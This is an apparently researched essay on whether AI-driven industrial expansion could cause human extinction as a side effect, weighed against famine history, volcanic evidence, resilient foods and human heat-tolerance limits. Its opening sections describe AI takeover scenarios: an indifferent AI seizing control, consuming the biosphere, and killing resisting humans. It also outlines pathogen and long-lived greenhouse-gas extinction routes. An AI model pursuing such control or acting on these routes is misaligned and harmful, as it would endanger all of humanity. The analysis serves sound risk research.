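# Resilient foods and human adaptability as limits on extinction as a side effect of AI industry

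## What is the disagreement about?

Side-effect extinction is the death of all humans as an unintended result of an AI's activity, such as industrial growth that makes the Earth unliveable. In such accounts, the AI is indifferent, meaning that it neither wants humans dead nor gives any weight to keeping them alive. People die roughly as animals do when engineers flood a valley for a reservoir. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known proponents of this view, said on the Clearer Thinking podcast (*Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, 2025) that if powerful AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

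Researchers who study nuclear winter and the collapse of power grids have worked out how humanity might eat when ordinary farming fails. Their results suggest that humans are harder to wipe out than the argument about AI implies. The dispute concerns future AI systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, but also notes recent cases of AI agents acting on their own and maliciously.

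### The argument in four steps

Its proponents tell the argument in various ways, but most versions fit this outline:

1. An indifferent AI gains control and expands its industry.
2. The expansion alters the climate, the land or the sunlight that reaches the ground.
3. Even a modest alteration starves or overheats most people.
4. The alteration continues and kills the rest.

AISafety.info is a site where specialists and volunteers answer common questions about AI. Its article *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* accepts that many people would survive even a global nuclear war. But it argues that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with uncontested control could grow its industry exponentially, and much faster than human economies grow. Blast radius limits the damage from a nuclear explosion and antibodies limit a pandemic, but only the solar system's supply of matter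 and energy would limit this growth. Long before reaching that limit, the industry might cover the land with factories and data centres and scorch it with waste heat, capture all the sun's energy, chill the planet to make computing more efficient, or take the planet apart for raw materials.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that such an AI would use the Earth's resources, even though space holds far more, because burning living matter for energy early would let it do everything else sooner. He recalls, from a calculation he had not redone for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If he is right, the gain equals about ten days of solar collection, which would matter only to an AI that values small head starts and gives no weight to what it burns.

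Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "unintentional omnicide" for cases where processes involving AI kill all humans though nobody involved has that goal. They illustrate it with a story in which machines gain control without a coup. Humanoid robots become common, win legal rights and then join the workforce as legal persons. They soon make up most of the world's producers and consumers, and humans become a minority of voters. Region by region, solar panels and machine infrastructure turn out to be more profitable than crops. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines builds up in some places. People protest but have no economic or political power, and machines kill those who turn violent. Within a few years after farming ends worldwide, most of the remaining humans starve or die of other side effects.

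The story gives a mechanism for the third step, which AISafety.info's answer does not. An economy can starve people just by outbidding them for land, even while the atmosphere is intact. But the story does not estimate how much land the machines would need or what people could eat without farms.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes three ways an AI might kill people: as a side effect of industrial growth, in the course of seizing or keeping power, or because it actively wants them dead. Only the first is side-effect extinction. According to the post, whether that happens depends on whether keeping people alive takes more resources than the AI is willing to give up. Redwood Research estimates that keeping them alive would probably take under a billionth of the available resources.

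Resilient foods and human adaptability bear only on the last two steps. Seaweed farming would not prevent a takeover or slow the growth of robot factories, but it might falsify the claim that modest changes kill most people, and perhaps weaken the claim that further changes kill the rest. These two claims differ in importance. The end states in AISafety.info's answer are not modest, and if growth continues until the planet is dismantled, surviving the early damage only delays extinction. Early survival matters a great deal if growth halts. AISafety.info allows for this possibility, since its list of ways people might live through superintelligence includes an AI that people stop partway through its takeover and one that ends up caring about them a little.

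### Most people, nearly everyone, everyone

Writers on both sides often fail to distinguish between three very different outcomes: most people die, fewer than 5,000 people remain, or nobody remains. If nine in ten people died, 800 million would remain. The second outcome was the definition of extinction in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022. From a population of eight billion, it requires a mortality fraction (the share of people who die beyond normal deaths) of about 99.99994%.

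Critch and Tsimerman's paper is inconsistent about how many people die. Its abstract defines omnicide as the killing of "all or almost all humans". In the chapter on unintentional omnicide, they promise a scenario in which all humans die, but the story ends with the death of "most remaining humans". Showing that most remaining humans would die falls far short of showing that everyone would.

It is harder to judge how close a few thousand survivors would be to extinction. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. His team is more guarded in its report, warning that a collapsed society would be so vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe that the risk of extinction could be high even with a viable population still alive (quoted in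 The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). So survivors who could rebuild under stable conditions may still die out if conditions keep getting worse.

### The tournament's case for resilience

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and 89 experts. Rose Hadshar and the institute later compiled the forecasts about AI and the teams' written arguments.

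One team said the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people was perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI. Forecasters supported this argument with examples of people in remote places. Two million people live in the Sahara, and one team estimated that uncontacted peoples, who need nothing from the wider economy, number about ten thousand, twice the 5,000 threshold. Another team argued that an AI at war with its human rivals would have no more reason to hunt down villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons. The forecasters thought even a "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of an AI with one absurd goal, was unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for people.

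These are good arguments against an AI that has to find its victims, but they are much weaker against side effects. A tribe can avoid a pandemic by keeping to itself, but it can't avoid a change in the atmosphere or climate. One team of forecasters imagined an AI that lowers the oxygen content of the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and another imagined an AI that cools the planet for the sake of its servers. Remoteness still helps against the third step, because people who never relied on trade or electricity lose little when both disappear, and people spread across many climates will not all reach their limits at once.

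The forecasts suggest that the participants thought resilience was a weaker defence against AI than against nuclear war. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median forecast for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely the forecasters thought a catastrophe was to lead to extinction.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Catastrophe | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Second as a share of first |
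|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

Superforecasters' median estimates imply about a one in fifty chance that a nuclear catastrophe would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, and an almost one in five chance that an AI catastrophe would. These figures are ratios of medians rather than true conditional probabilities, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

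Some of the superforecasters' low absolute estimates also reflect doubt that advanced AI will arrive in time. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated the risk again on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour) exists by 2070. Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and their median for extinction by 2200 was 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, though skill at short-range questions may not carry over to forecasts for the end of the century.

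### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains the method in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to refute their starting hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They counted only the death of every human as extinction. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try.

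The nuclear war scenario did not refute the hypothesis. The nine nuclear states hold more than 12,000 warheads, too few to target everyone directly or to irradiate all usable farmland. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most flammable material, the fires would send less ash into the atmosphere than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The team could not rule out extinction from pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, 160 times the tournament's threshold. A combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100%, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

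Climate change was the route to extinction that came closest to refuting the hypothesis. People would survive ordinary warming from carbon dioxide by moving, to the poles if necessary. But some greenhouse gases are far stronger and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere habitable. The report, as quoted by The Sociable, calls this "a true extinction threat" but says it is unclear what part an AI would play.

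Vermeer concludes from this that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade and deceive people, and the ability to keep going without them. That conclusion is reasonable for the routes RAND studied, but all of them were deliberate. The side-effect argument assumes that AI already has control and that there is an AI economy (mines, factories, power plants and computers that AI and robots run and can expand without human workers). The remaining question is whether the AI would have to aim at extinction. According to The Sociable's account, RAND thought the greenhouse-gas route had to be intentional because the producer would have to hide it from human observers. The producer would no longer need to hide it if no human authority could shut the factories. An indifferent AI would still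 need some industrial reason to make such gases and let them escape, and RAND's work neither identifies such a reason nor rules one out. It does show that an industry of today's size could produce the quantity involved.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks, makes a related objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that had won control in this way could then take as long as it liked to kill everyone else. The reply is about deliberate killing, but its point about time also applies to side effects, because being able to survive the first years would not protect people from a process that can continue indefinitely.

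### What makes a food resilient

A resilient food is one that people can produce on a scale that feeds a large share of the population. Production must continue during the catastrophe, which excludes stored grain, and it must start quickly. In *Resilient foods*, a 2024 review of the research in Existential Crunch, Florian Jehn puts the world's food reserves at less than a year of supply, so an orchard planted after the disaster would bear fruit too late.

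The research covers two main kinds of catastrophe. A sunlight-loss catastrophe ("abrupt sunlight reduction scenario") is a sudden, large fall in the sunlight reaching the surface, as after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. The cold, dark and dry conditions could cut crop yields by up to about 90%. An industry-loss catastrophe ("global catastrophic infrastructure loss") is a worldwide failure of electricity and industry while the sun still shines. A severe solar storm or an electromagnetic pulse could cause one. Without fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, crop yields could fall by up to about 75%. Either catastrophe could last several years.

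A loss of sunlight and a loss of industry call for nearly opposite foods. Single-cell protein, a flour-like food from microbes that grow in tanks on methane or another energy source, needs working industry but no sunlight, while simple greenhouses need sunlight and little else. Seaweed suits both cases because it grows well in weak light and with very basic equipment. Jehn cautions that nobody knows how feasible it would be to scale up such foods in a real emergency.

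An AI economy could produce something like either catastrophe. Dust or shading structures would dim the sun, and an AI that kept all the electricity and fertiliser for itself would leave people without industry, even though the factories were still running. Critch and Tsimerman's story matches neither case, because the sun still shines and the power stations work, but people lack land.

The food energy needed in each of these cases can be estimated from an average requirement of 2,100 kilocalories per person per day. That is about 8.8 million joules a day, or roughly 100 watts of continuous power. Five thousand people would need half a megawatt, and eight billion about 0.8 terawatts. These figures count only the energy in the food people eat. Growing or manufacturing the food takes more, and how much more varies enormously by method.

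## What share of people died in the worst famines and climate shocks?

The worst famines on record killed between a tenth and a quarter of the people in the countries they struck, far short of the 99.99994% who would have to die today to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Perhaps one person in four died in Finland's famine of 1696–97, the highest share reported for any famine in *Famine and Disease in Economic History* (Alfani and Ó Gráda, 2018). In Iceland, about 8,000 more people than normal, or a sixth of the population, died in the two years after the Laki fissure erupted in 1783, according to *More poison than words can describe* (Wieners and Hálfdanarson, 2024).

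The table compares these cases with other severe famines. The shares for northern Europe in 1315–17, Finland in the 1860s, Kazakhstan and China are rough estimates that historians commonly quote.

| Famine | Main cause | Excess deaths | Population | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe, 1315–17 | Rain, failed harvests | Uncertain | About 30 million | 5–15% |
| France, 1693–97 | Failed harvests | Up to 1.5 million | About 22 million | Up to 7% |
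| Finland, 1696–97 | Cold, failed harvests | Uncertain | Uncertain | Up to 25% |
| Estonia and Latvia, 1696–97 | Cold, failed harvests | Uncertain | Uncertain | About 20% |
| Ireland, 1740–41 | Extreme cold | 310,000–480,000 | 2.4 million | 13–20% |
| Iceland, 1784–85 | Eruption, death of livestock | About 8,000 | 49,600 | 16% |
| Ireland, 1846–50 | Potato blight | About 1 million | About 8.5 million | 12% |
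| Finland, 1866–68 | Cold, failed harvests | About 150,000 | 1.8 million | 8% |
| Kazakhstan, 1930–33 | Forced collectivisation | About 1.5 million | About 6.5 million | About 23% |
| China, 1959–61 | Great Leap Forward | 15–45 million | About 650 million | 2–7% |

Few of these figures rest on a count of the dead. Ireland had no civil registration of deaths in the 1840s, so its toll of one million is an informed guess, and the toll for 1740–41 is even less certain. Estimates for China depend on how many deaths are assumed to have gone unregistered and what death rate is taken as normal. Many Kazakhs fled across the border, which makes it hard to separate deaths from emigration, but the ethnic Kazakh population probably lost more than a third of its members. Iceland has good records, but its often-quoted loss of almost 20% is the fall in population, which reflects fewer births as well as deaths.

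The share also depends on the area counted. Þingeyjarsýsla, in north-eastern Iceland, had 8.5 times its normal number of deaths in 1784–85, which implies that around three in ten of its people died in two years. As a share of the whole world's population, China's famine killed between 0.5% and 1.5%. Alfani and Ó Gráda cite an estimate of 50 to 100 million deaths from the influenza of 1918–19, which would be about 3–6% of everyone then alive. The first wave of the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people of Europe and the Mediterranean.

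### How famine kills

Ó Gráda's definition of famine covers deaths from starvation and from "hunger-induced diseases". Before antibiotics, infections such as typhus and dysentery usually killed more people than starvation. Hunger weakens people's resistance to infection, and when they leave home to look for food, they crowd together and carry lice and germs. Small children and old people make up most of the dead. Men usually die at higher rates than women, probably in part because women have more body fat and need less food.

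The Laki fissure in Iceland erupted from June 1783 to February 1784 and released about 120 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, along with ash that carried fluorine. Icelanders got half their calories from dairy products, and the haze and ash ruined the grass and poisoned the livestock. Wieners and Hálfdanarson collected almost 5,000 burials from parish registers and found that deaths did not rise in 1783 but peaked around June 1784 and again in March 1785. Both times, the pastors recorded a surge in deaths from hunger. In the north-east, people died in the spring of 1784 at 24 times the normal rate.

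Hunger killed a relatively large number of people in the prime of life, especially paupers and farmhands. An epidemic that the pastors called *landfarsótt* ("land-travelling disease") mostly killed the very young and the old, and it also reached farmers and their families. Infection during a famine can therefore also kill people in households that still have food.

Wieners and Hálfdanarson find little support for other researchers' proposal that Laki's gases and fluorine killed many Icelanders directly. People complained of the stench and struggled for breath, but respiratory illness accounted for 3.2% of recorded deaths in the second half of 1783, against 3.0% a year earlier. One model implies that the haze killed about 400 people that year, but the death rate from everything else would then have been lower than in any year between 1750 and 1800. The poison seems to have killed people mainly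 by killing their animals. This is some evidence against the idea that polluted air quickly kills a country's population, though Laki's haze came and went over several months, while the pollution in Critch and Tsimerman's story about machine industry keeps building up.

### Why most people lived

Counties that lost more livestock did not reliably lose more people. Wieners and Hálfdanarson put the correlation at 0.41 or 0.21, depending on the measure of mortality, and neither value is statistically significant. Much of the difference between counties came from access to other food. People on the western coasts could fish, and most of them had enough food stored to get through the first winter. In northern Þingeyjarsýsla, hard winters had killed much of the livestock before the eruption began, sea ice hampered fishing in spring, and the boats caught nothing even in the summer of 1784.

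Some people also survived by leaving. Animals near the volcano died within weeks, which gave about 500 of the district's 1,964 inhabitants time to leave, many of them before winter. The refugees strained the fishing districts that took them in, crowding into huts where disease spread easily. One county official complained that 50 boats lay idle because the usual seasonal crews from the north had not come.

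Danish food aid in 1784 amounted to about two weeks of extra provisions for Iceland, and it began to arrive only in the summer, too late for the north-east. Five-sixths of Icelanders survived even though they lost most of their sheep and horses and half their cattle. This is probably the best historical evidence for resilience in the table, because so little help came from abroad.

Ireland's survivors depended more on the outside world. Potatoes almost disappeared for several years in a row, in a country that relied on them more heavily than any other before or since. Private charity was not enough, and the authorities withdrew almost all public relief while people were still dying. About a million people emigrated, which Alfani and Ó Gráda say prevented a higher death toll. If all the emigrants had stayed and died, about 24% of the population would have died instead of 12%.

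A history of the 1315–17 famine in Britain, quoted in Philobiblon's *Notes from Experiencing Famine in Fourteenth-Century Britain*, puts the fall in gross crop yields at 25%, 25% and 14% in three successive years. It argues that institutions, including the manorial customs for dividing the crop, helped to turn this shortage into famine. Whatever the balance of causes, two years with a quarter less grain were enough to start a famine that killed roughly a tenth of the people. The harvests then recovered. A sunlight-loss catastrophe could cut yields by 90%, which is far too large a fall to extrapolate to from this famine.

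### The Toba eruption

Some prehistoric climate shocks were larger, but their death tolls are unknown. About 74,000 years ago, the volcano Toba, on Sumatra, erupted in what was probably the largest eruption humans have witnessed, roughly a thousand times the size of Pinatubo's in 1991. Beginning in the 1990s, some researchers argued that its sulphur caused a volcanic winter that nearly wiped out *Homo sapiens*.

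Archaeological evidence has mostly contradicted them. Smith, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Thrived in South Africa through the Toba Eruption*, found microscopic glass from Toba at two sites around Pinnacle Point, on the south coast of South Africa. They used the glass to locate the eruption in the layers of human debris. People there thrived during and after the eruption, and Smith and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the coast's unusually rich resources and to fully modern human behaviour. Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, report that people lived in northern India both before and after the eruption.

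At Shinfa-Metema 1, a site in north-west Ethiopia, people relied more on fish as the dry season grew longer, according to UT Austin's *Surviving a Volcanic Supereruption May Have Facilitated Human Dispersal Out of Africa*. Fish are easy to catch when a river shrinks to isolated pools. Zimmer (2024) writes in the New York Times that the effects seem to have lasted only a few years, after which the rains and the game returned and people went back to hunting.

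Toba probably did not make life very hard in Africa, which weakens these findings as evidence of human toughness. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, studied mud from Lake Chala, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania. Sediment there settles in yearly bands, dark in the wet months and pale in the cool dry season, when the lake water mixes more deeply and microscopic algae called diatoms bloom. A film of Toba ash 0.3 millimetres thick lies near the top of a dark band, and the pale band above it is thick, which indicates an unusually cool or long dry season. The next rains were weak, but by the third year the lake had returned to ordinary seasons.

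Park and colleagues conclude that the acute drought lasted less than two years. To estimate the cooling, they compared the chemical signal in the mud with the lake's other swings over about 450 years and with the much colder conditions that would have mixed the lake to the bottom. Their best estimate of the maximum cooling is about 0.5 °C. They think the eruption is unlikely to have significantly affected people in Africa, though it may have done so in places buried by thick ash, such as parts of India.

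South-east Arabia may have fared worse. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* describes a gap in human occupation there between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago and suggests that the Toba eruption could have caused a local extinction. By those dates, the gap begins about 6,000 years before the eruption, so a drying climate explains it at least as well. The Arabian case is still a useful caution, because archaeologists find it much easier to show that some people lived through an event than to find those who died.

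### Was there a bottleneck 930,000 years ago?

A much older event, if it happened, brought the ancestors of modern humans far closer to extinction. Hu and colleagues reported in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023) that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed at that level for about 117,000 years. They inferred this from the genomes of 3,154 living people, using a program called FitCoal. It takes counts of how many genomes carry each genetic variant and searches for the history of population size that best fits them.

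Very different population histories can produce nearly the same tally. To test FitCoal, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, constructed a history with only a mild decline but nearly the same tally as the proposed bottleneck. When they gave FitCoal the exact tally from the mild history, it inferred a sharp crash that was not in that history. Two other programs recovered the mild history roughly correctly from genomes simulated under it. Deng and colleagues also found it odd that Hu's team had detected the crash in African populations but not in others, since the ancestors of non-Africans split off less than 100,000 years ago and should have inherited the same signal. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a model with the bottleneck fits the genetic data worse than one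 without it.

The proponents replied in July 2026 with *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared FitCoal with mushi, the program Deng's team had used to construct the alternative history, against ten billion simulations. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal matched the benchmark in 194 of 215 categories, while mushi was off by about two orders of magnitude. FitCoal also recovered a bottleneck from data simulated with one, and the team now reports no significant difference between Africans and non-Africans. That last result would remove one objection, but FitCoal could detect real bottlenecks and still infer false ones, which was Deng's main criticism.

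The fossil evidence is inconclusive. Zhou and colleagues point to a gap in the African record. But in a commentary on the original 2023 paper, quoted by Popular Archaeology, the archaeologist Nick Ashton and the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer had already argued that humans were probably widespread inside and outside Africa at the time, and that whatever happened therefore had limited or short-lived effects on other human populations.

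Even if the bottleneck was real, we can't use it to estimate what share of people died. A population can shrink to 1,280 breeders over thousands of years because births fall slightly short of deaths, without an unusual share of people dying in any year. The bottleneck would show that a group near or below the tournament's 5,000-person threshold can last for more than 100,000 years, but the critics' case is strong enough to make it unreliable evidence.

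### A population that vanished

Norse Greenland is the best-known European society to have disappeared completely. Farmers from Iceland settled there in the 980s, and the population eventually reached perhaps 2,000 to 3,000, in two settlements several hundred kilometres apart. The smaller Western Settlement was empty by about 1400. The last written record from the Eastern Settlement is of a wedding in 1408, and the Norse were gone within a century.

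Scholars disagree about why the Norse settlements in Greenland disappeared. The climate cooled, sea ice made voyages more dangerous, rising seas flooded pasture, and Europeans lost interest in walrus ivory, the settlers' main export. The chemistry of the settlers' bones shows that they adapted by eating more and more seafood, mainly seal. Archaeologists have found no sign of a single mass death. Young people may have sailed away over several generations until too few remained to run the farms. Nobody knows what fraction of the population died early.

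The Inuit, who had spread along the same coasts of Greenland during the Norse period, lived through the cooling with kayaks, skin clothing and techniques for hunting seals through the ice, so the climate alone cannot explain why the Norse settlements ended. The skills of the Norse and their dependence on ships from Europe also mattered. The case gives reason to doubt that a few thousand survivors would be enough to prevent extinction, because it shows that a group of that size can dwindle to nothing under pressures far milder than those that AISafety.info's article on takeover describes. The Norse could also emigrate, an option that survivors of a global catastrophe would not have.

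### From regional famines to a global one

In almost every case in the table, people could go elsewhere or get food from elsewhere. The Irish could go to America, Icelanders could walk to the coast, and even meagre relief came from places with food to spare. Alfani and Ó Gráda attribute the rarity of famine today to early warnings, resilient societies and the globalisation of disaster relief. But a worldwide harvest failure could leave no surplus anywhere to send as relief.

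Most people in historical famines also farmed, herded or fished for a living, so a family that survived the winter often knew how to produce food in the spring. More than half of people now live in towns and buy their food. On the other hand, modern societies understand infection, can move grain across oceans in weeks and have scientists who can work out in advance what else is edible. Which differences would matter more depends on whether industry keeps running for people's benefit, and there is no historical example of a whole industrial world losing its industry.

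Another objection is that our ancestors' survival of past eruptions, taken alone, is weak evidence about how dangerous those eruptions were, because only a species that survived can study the record. Philosophers call this an observer-selection effect. Suppose ten eruptions each had an even chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all ten would be 1 in 1,024, but anyone who later studied the record would still find that humans had survived every one.

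The objection applies less to the rest of the evidence. Historians would exist today even if everyone in Iceland had died in 1785, so regional mortality fractions are largely free of this bias. The estimate of half a degree of cooling from Lake Chala comes from mud and algae, which would show the same thing if humans had died out. Shocks that nearly killed everyone would also have left survivors to study them. If such shocks had been common, we would expect clear traces of several that killed 99% of people, but the two best-known candidates are an eruption that brought modest cooling and a short drought to East Africa, and a population crash inferred from a disputed reading of the genome. None of this evidence applies to an AI economy, which has no precedent at any scale.

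The worst recorded shocks were much further from extinction than their death rates may suggest. At its worst, the Black Death killed half the population. To reduce eight billion people to fewer than 5,000, it would have to strike the whole world at that rate 21 times in succession, with no births in between. At Finland's rate of one in four, it would take 50 famines. In reality the death rate would not stay constant, since each catastrophe might leave the survivors either better practised at coping or too weak and scattered to go on.

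History suggests that up to about a quarter of people die when harvests fail across a country for a few years, and perhaps a third or more of a single people or district. Epidemics have killed as many as half. No famine on record has killed most of a population of millions, but in none did people lose nearly all their crops and have nowhere else to go. There is no historical death rate to apply to a shock of that kind, or to one that never ends.

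## How much heat, cold and hunger can a human body survive?

A lean adult can live for about two months without food, and people with good clothing and fuel survive Siberian winters at −50 °C. But air that is hot and humid enough to stop sweat from cooling the skin can kill a healthy person within a day, even in the shade with plenty to drink. This difference between cold and heat matters because an AI economy might chill the planet or heat it.

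### How the body sheds heat

Nearly all the energy people eat ends up as heat, so a resting adult gives off about 100 watts. The body must lose this heat as fast as it produces it. If a 70-kilogram person lost none, their core temperature would rise by about 1.5 °C an hour, from the normal 37 °C to a fatal 43 °C in roughly four hours.

In cool air, heat passes directly from the skin to its surroundings. When the air is warmer than the skin, heat flows the other way, and the body has to cool itself by sweating. Evaporating about 150 millilitres of sweat an hour is enough to remove the heat a resting body produces. But very humid air can take up little more water vapour, so sweat drips off without cooling the body.

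Wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool a surface in given air, accounts for both effects. Meteorologists measure it by covering the bulb of a thermometer with wet cloth and blowing air over it. It equals the ordinary air temperature when the air is saturated and is lower when the air is drier. At 46 °C and 10% relative humidity, for instance, it is about 22 °C.

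Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, derived a physical limit from wet-bulb temperature. Skin normally stays at 35 °C or below so that heat can flow to it from the core. If the wet-bulb temperature is above 35 °C, neither contact with the air nor evaporation can cool skin that is at 35 °C, however strong the wind. The core then warms, and the person is at risk of dying within a few hours. Fitness and acclimatisation can't overcome this limit, because it follows from the second law of thermodynamics.

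Sherwood and Huber thought the true limit for a six-hour peak was probably close to 35 °C, though it could be a degree or two off. They expected people to tolerate less in practice, because the calculation assumes someone naked, resting, out of the sun and doused with water in a gale.

### Lower limits in the laboratory

Daniel Vecellio and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University tested the theory on people in 2022. According to ScienceAlert, they recruited 24 healthy adults aged 18 to 34. The volunteers did light physical activity in a chamber while the researchers raised the temperature or humidity to find the point at which a steady core temperature began to climb. Penn State puts that point at a wet-bulb temperature of 30–31 °C in warm, humid air and only 25–28 °C in hot, dry air. The team's later commentary, *Why not 35°C?* (2024), gives 30.6 °C for humid conditions.

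The wet-bulb limit is lower in dry air. Sweat evaporates easily there, but very hot air also heats the skin, and the sweat glands can't make sweat fast enough to offset it. So no single wet-bulb temperature is the limit in all climates.

Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues (2023), in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, built this into a model of resting women in the shade. They defined death as a core temperature of 43 °C, which kills in 99.9% of cases, and calculated which conditions would cause it within six hours. In very humid air, their limits were within about a degree of Sherwood and Huber's. In dry air, they were much lower, especially for women over 65, who sweat less. At 25% humidity, a young woman in the model survives air temperatures up to 49.9 °C and one over 65 survives up to 45.4 °C.

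The model includes only heatstroke, but most heatwave deaths have other causes, such as heart failure. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that people died in the 2003 European and 2010 Russian heatwaves at wet-bulb temperatures below 28 °C. A heatwave can kill many old and sick people at temperatures far below those that would threaten a whole population.

### Holding steady and staying alive

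The Penn State trials measured when core temperature starts to climb, which is a much stricter test than survival. A body that can't stay at 37 °C may still settle at 38 or 39 °C, because warmer skin loses heat more easily. In *Is a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C the correct threshold for human survivability?*, Lu and Romps (2023) calculated both thresholds with a model of human heat regulation. They found that a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C is too hot for a healthy person in the shade to maintain a healthy core temperature, but not hot enough to kill them.

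In *HomoTherm*, Kearney, Mitchell and Maloney (2026) compared four models of human heat exchange. The model that Vanos and colleagues used fixes skin temperature at 35 °C and gave a survival limit of 35 °C wet-bulb for people able to sweat enough. The other three gave limits above 37 °C. In HomoTherm, the team's own model, the core and skin both warm up, so the body keeps losing heat in air that the fixed-skin model predicts would be deadly.

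| Work | People and conditions | What counts as the limit | Wet-bulb temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and Huber | Theory: naked, soaked and resting in strong wind | Skin at 35 °C can't lose heat | 35 °C |
| Penn State | 24 young adults, light activity | Core temperature begins to climb | 25–28 °C (hot, dry); 30–31 °C (warm, humid) |
| Vanos and colleagues | Model: young women resting in shade | Core at 43 °C within six hours | 25.8 °C (10% humidity); 34.3 °C (saturated) |
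| Vanos and colleagues | Model: women over 65 resting in shade | Core at 43 °C within six hours | 21.9 °C (10% humidity); 34.0 °C (saturated) |
| Kearney and colleagues | Three models: naked, light wind, ample sweat | Fatal core temperature | Above 37 °C |

Researchers can't test the fatal limit directly, but recent trials have kept people in severe heat for many hours. *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation* (Meade, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether limits like Penn State's hold over longer exposures. Twelve volunteers spent up to nine hours in a chamber at 42 °C and 57% humidity, a wet-bulb temperature of about 34 °C, and their core temperatures kept rising. The University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance* says many of them could not finish, while Grist says only a few could not. Grist also reports the team's estimate that heatstroke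 would set in after about 10 hours, or after 35 hours in slightly milder conditions.

*Core temperature-dependent leukocyte and neutrophil responses during prolonged heat exposure* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes trials in which healthy young adults sat doing office work in T-shirts and trousers. At wet-bulb temperatures of 32 and 33 °C, they stayed for the full eight hours. At 34 and 35 °C, the trials lasted between 2.8 and 8 hours, and the researchers stopped any in which core temperature reached 39 °C. Even if the shortest trial ended for that reason, core temperature rose by only about 0.75 °C an hour. At that rate, it would take around eight hours to reach 43 °C. The model by Vanos and colleagues predicts that young women would die within six hours at about 34 °C, so it may be somewhat pessimistic for people who are well hydrated and at rest.

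Some of the same researchers think the Penn State method underestimates how much heat people can tolerate. In *Humidity Ramp Protocols Systematically Underestimate Human Heat Tolerance Limits*, Wang, Xu and colleagues tested 26 young adults at 42 °C and varied how long the chamber stayed at each level of humidity. The body takes time to settle at a new temperature when humidity rises, so an experimenter who raises the humidity quickly may mistake a harmless adjustment for the start of an unstoppable rise in body temperature.

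This dispute is over a few degrees, and mostly about when people lose control of their body temperature. The survival limit for a healthy young adult at rest in humid air is probably at or somewhat above 35 °C, while for old people in dry heat it may be more than 10 °C lower. But in the Vanos model, no physical work is safe for young adults in very humid air above about 35.5 °C, so people may survive weather in which they can't farm, fish or repair anything.

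Sherwood and Huber found that extreme wet-bulb temperatures usually fall by only 2–3 °C overnight and return to within a degree of the same peak the next day, so nights bring little relief.

### How much warming would make land lethal

Sherwood and Huber compared the 35 °C limit with weather records for 1999–2008. In an ordinary year, the wet-bulb temperature peaked at about 30 °C in the worst places and most commonly at 26–27 °C. It would therefore have to rise by about 5 °C to reach the limit in the worst places and by 8.5 °C in typical ones. In their climate model, these peaks rose by only 0.75 °C for each degree of average global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than higher latitudes. At that rate, the worst places would reach the limit at about 7 °C of global warming and typical places at about 11 °C.

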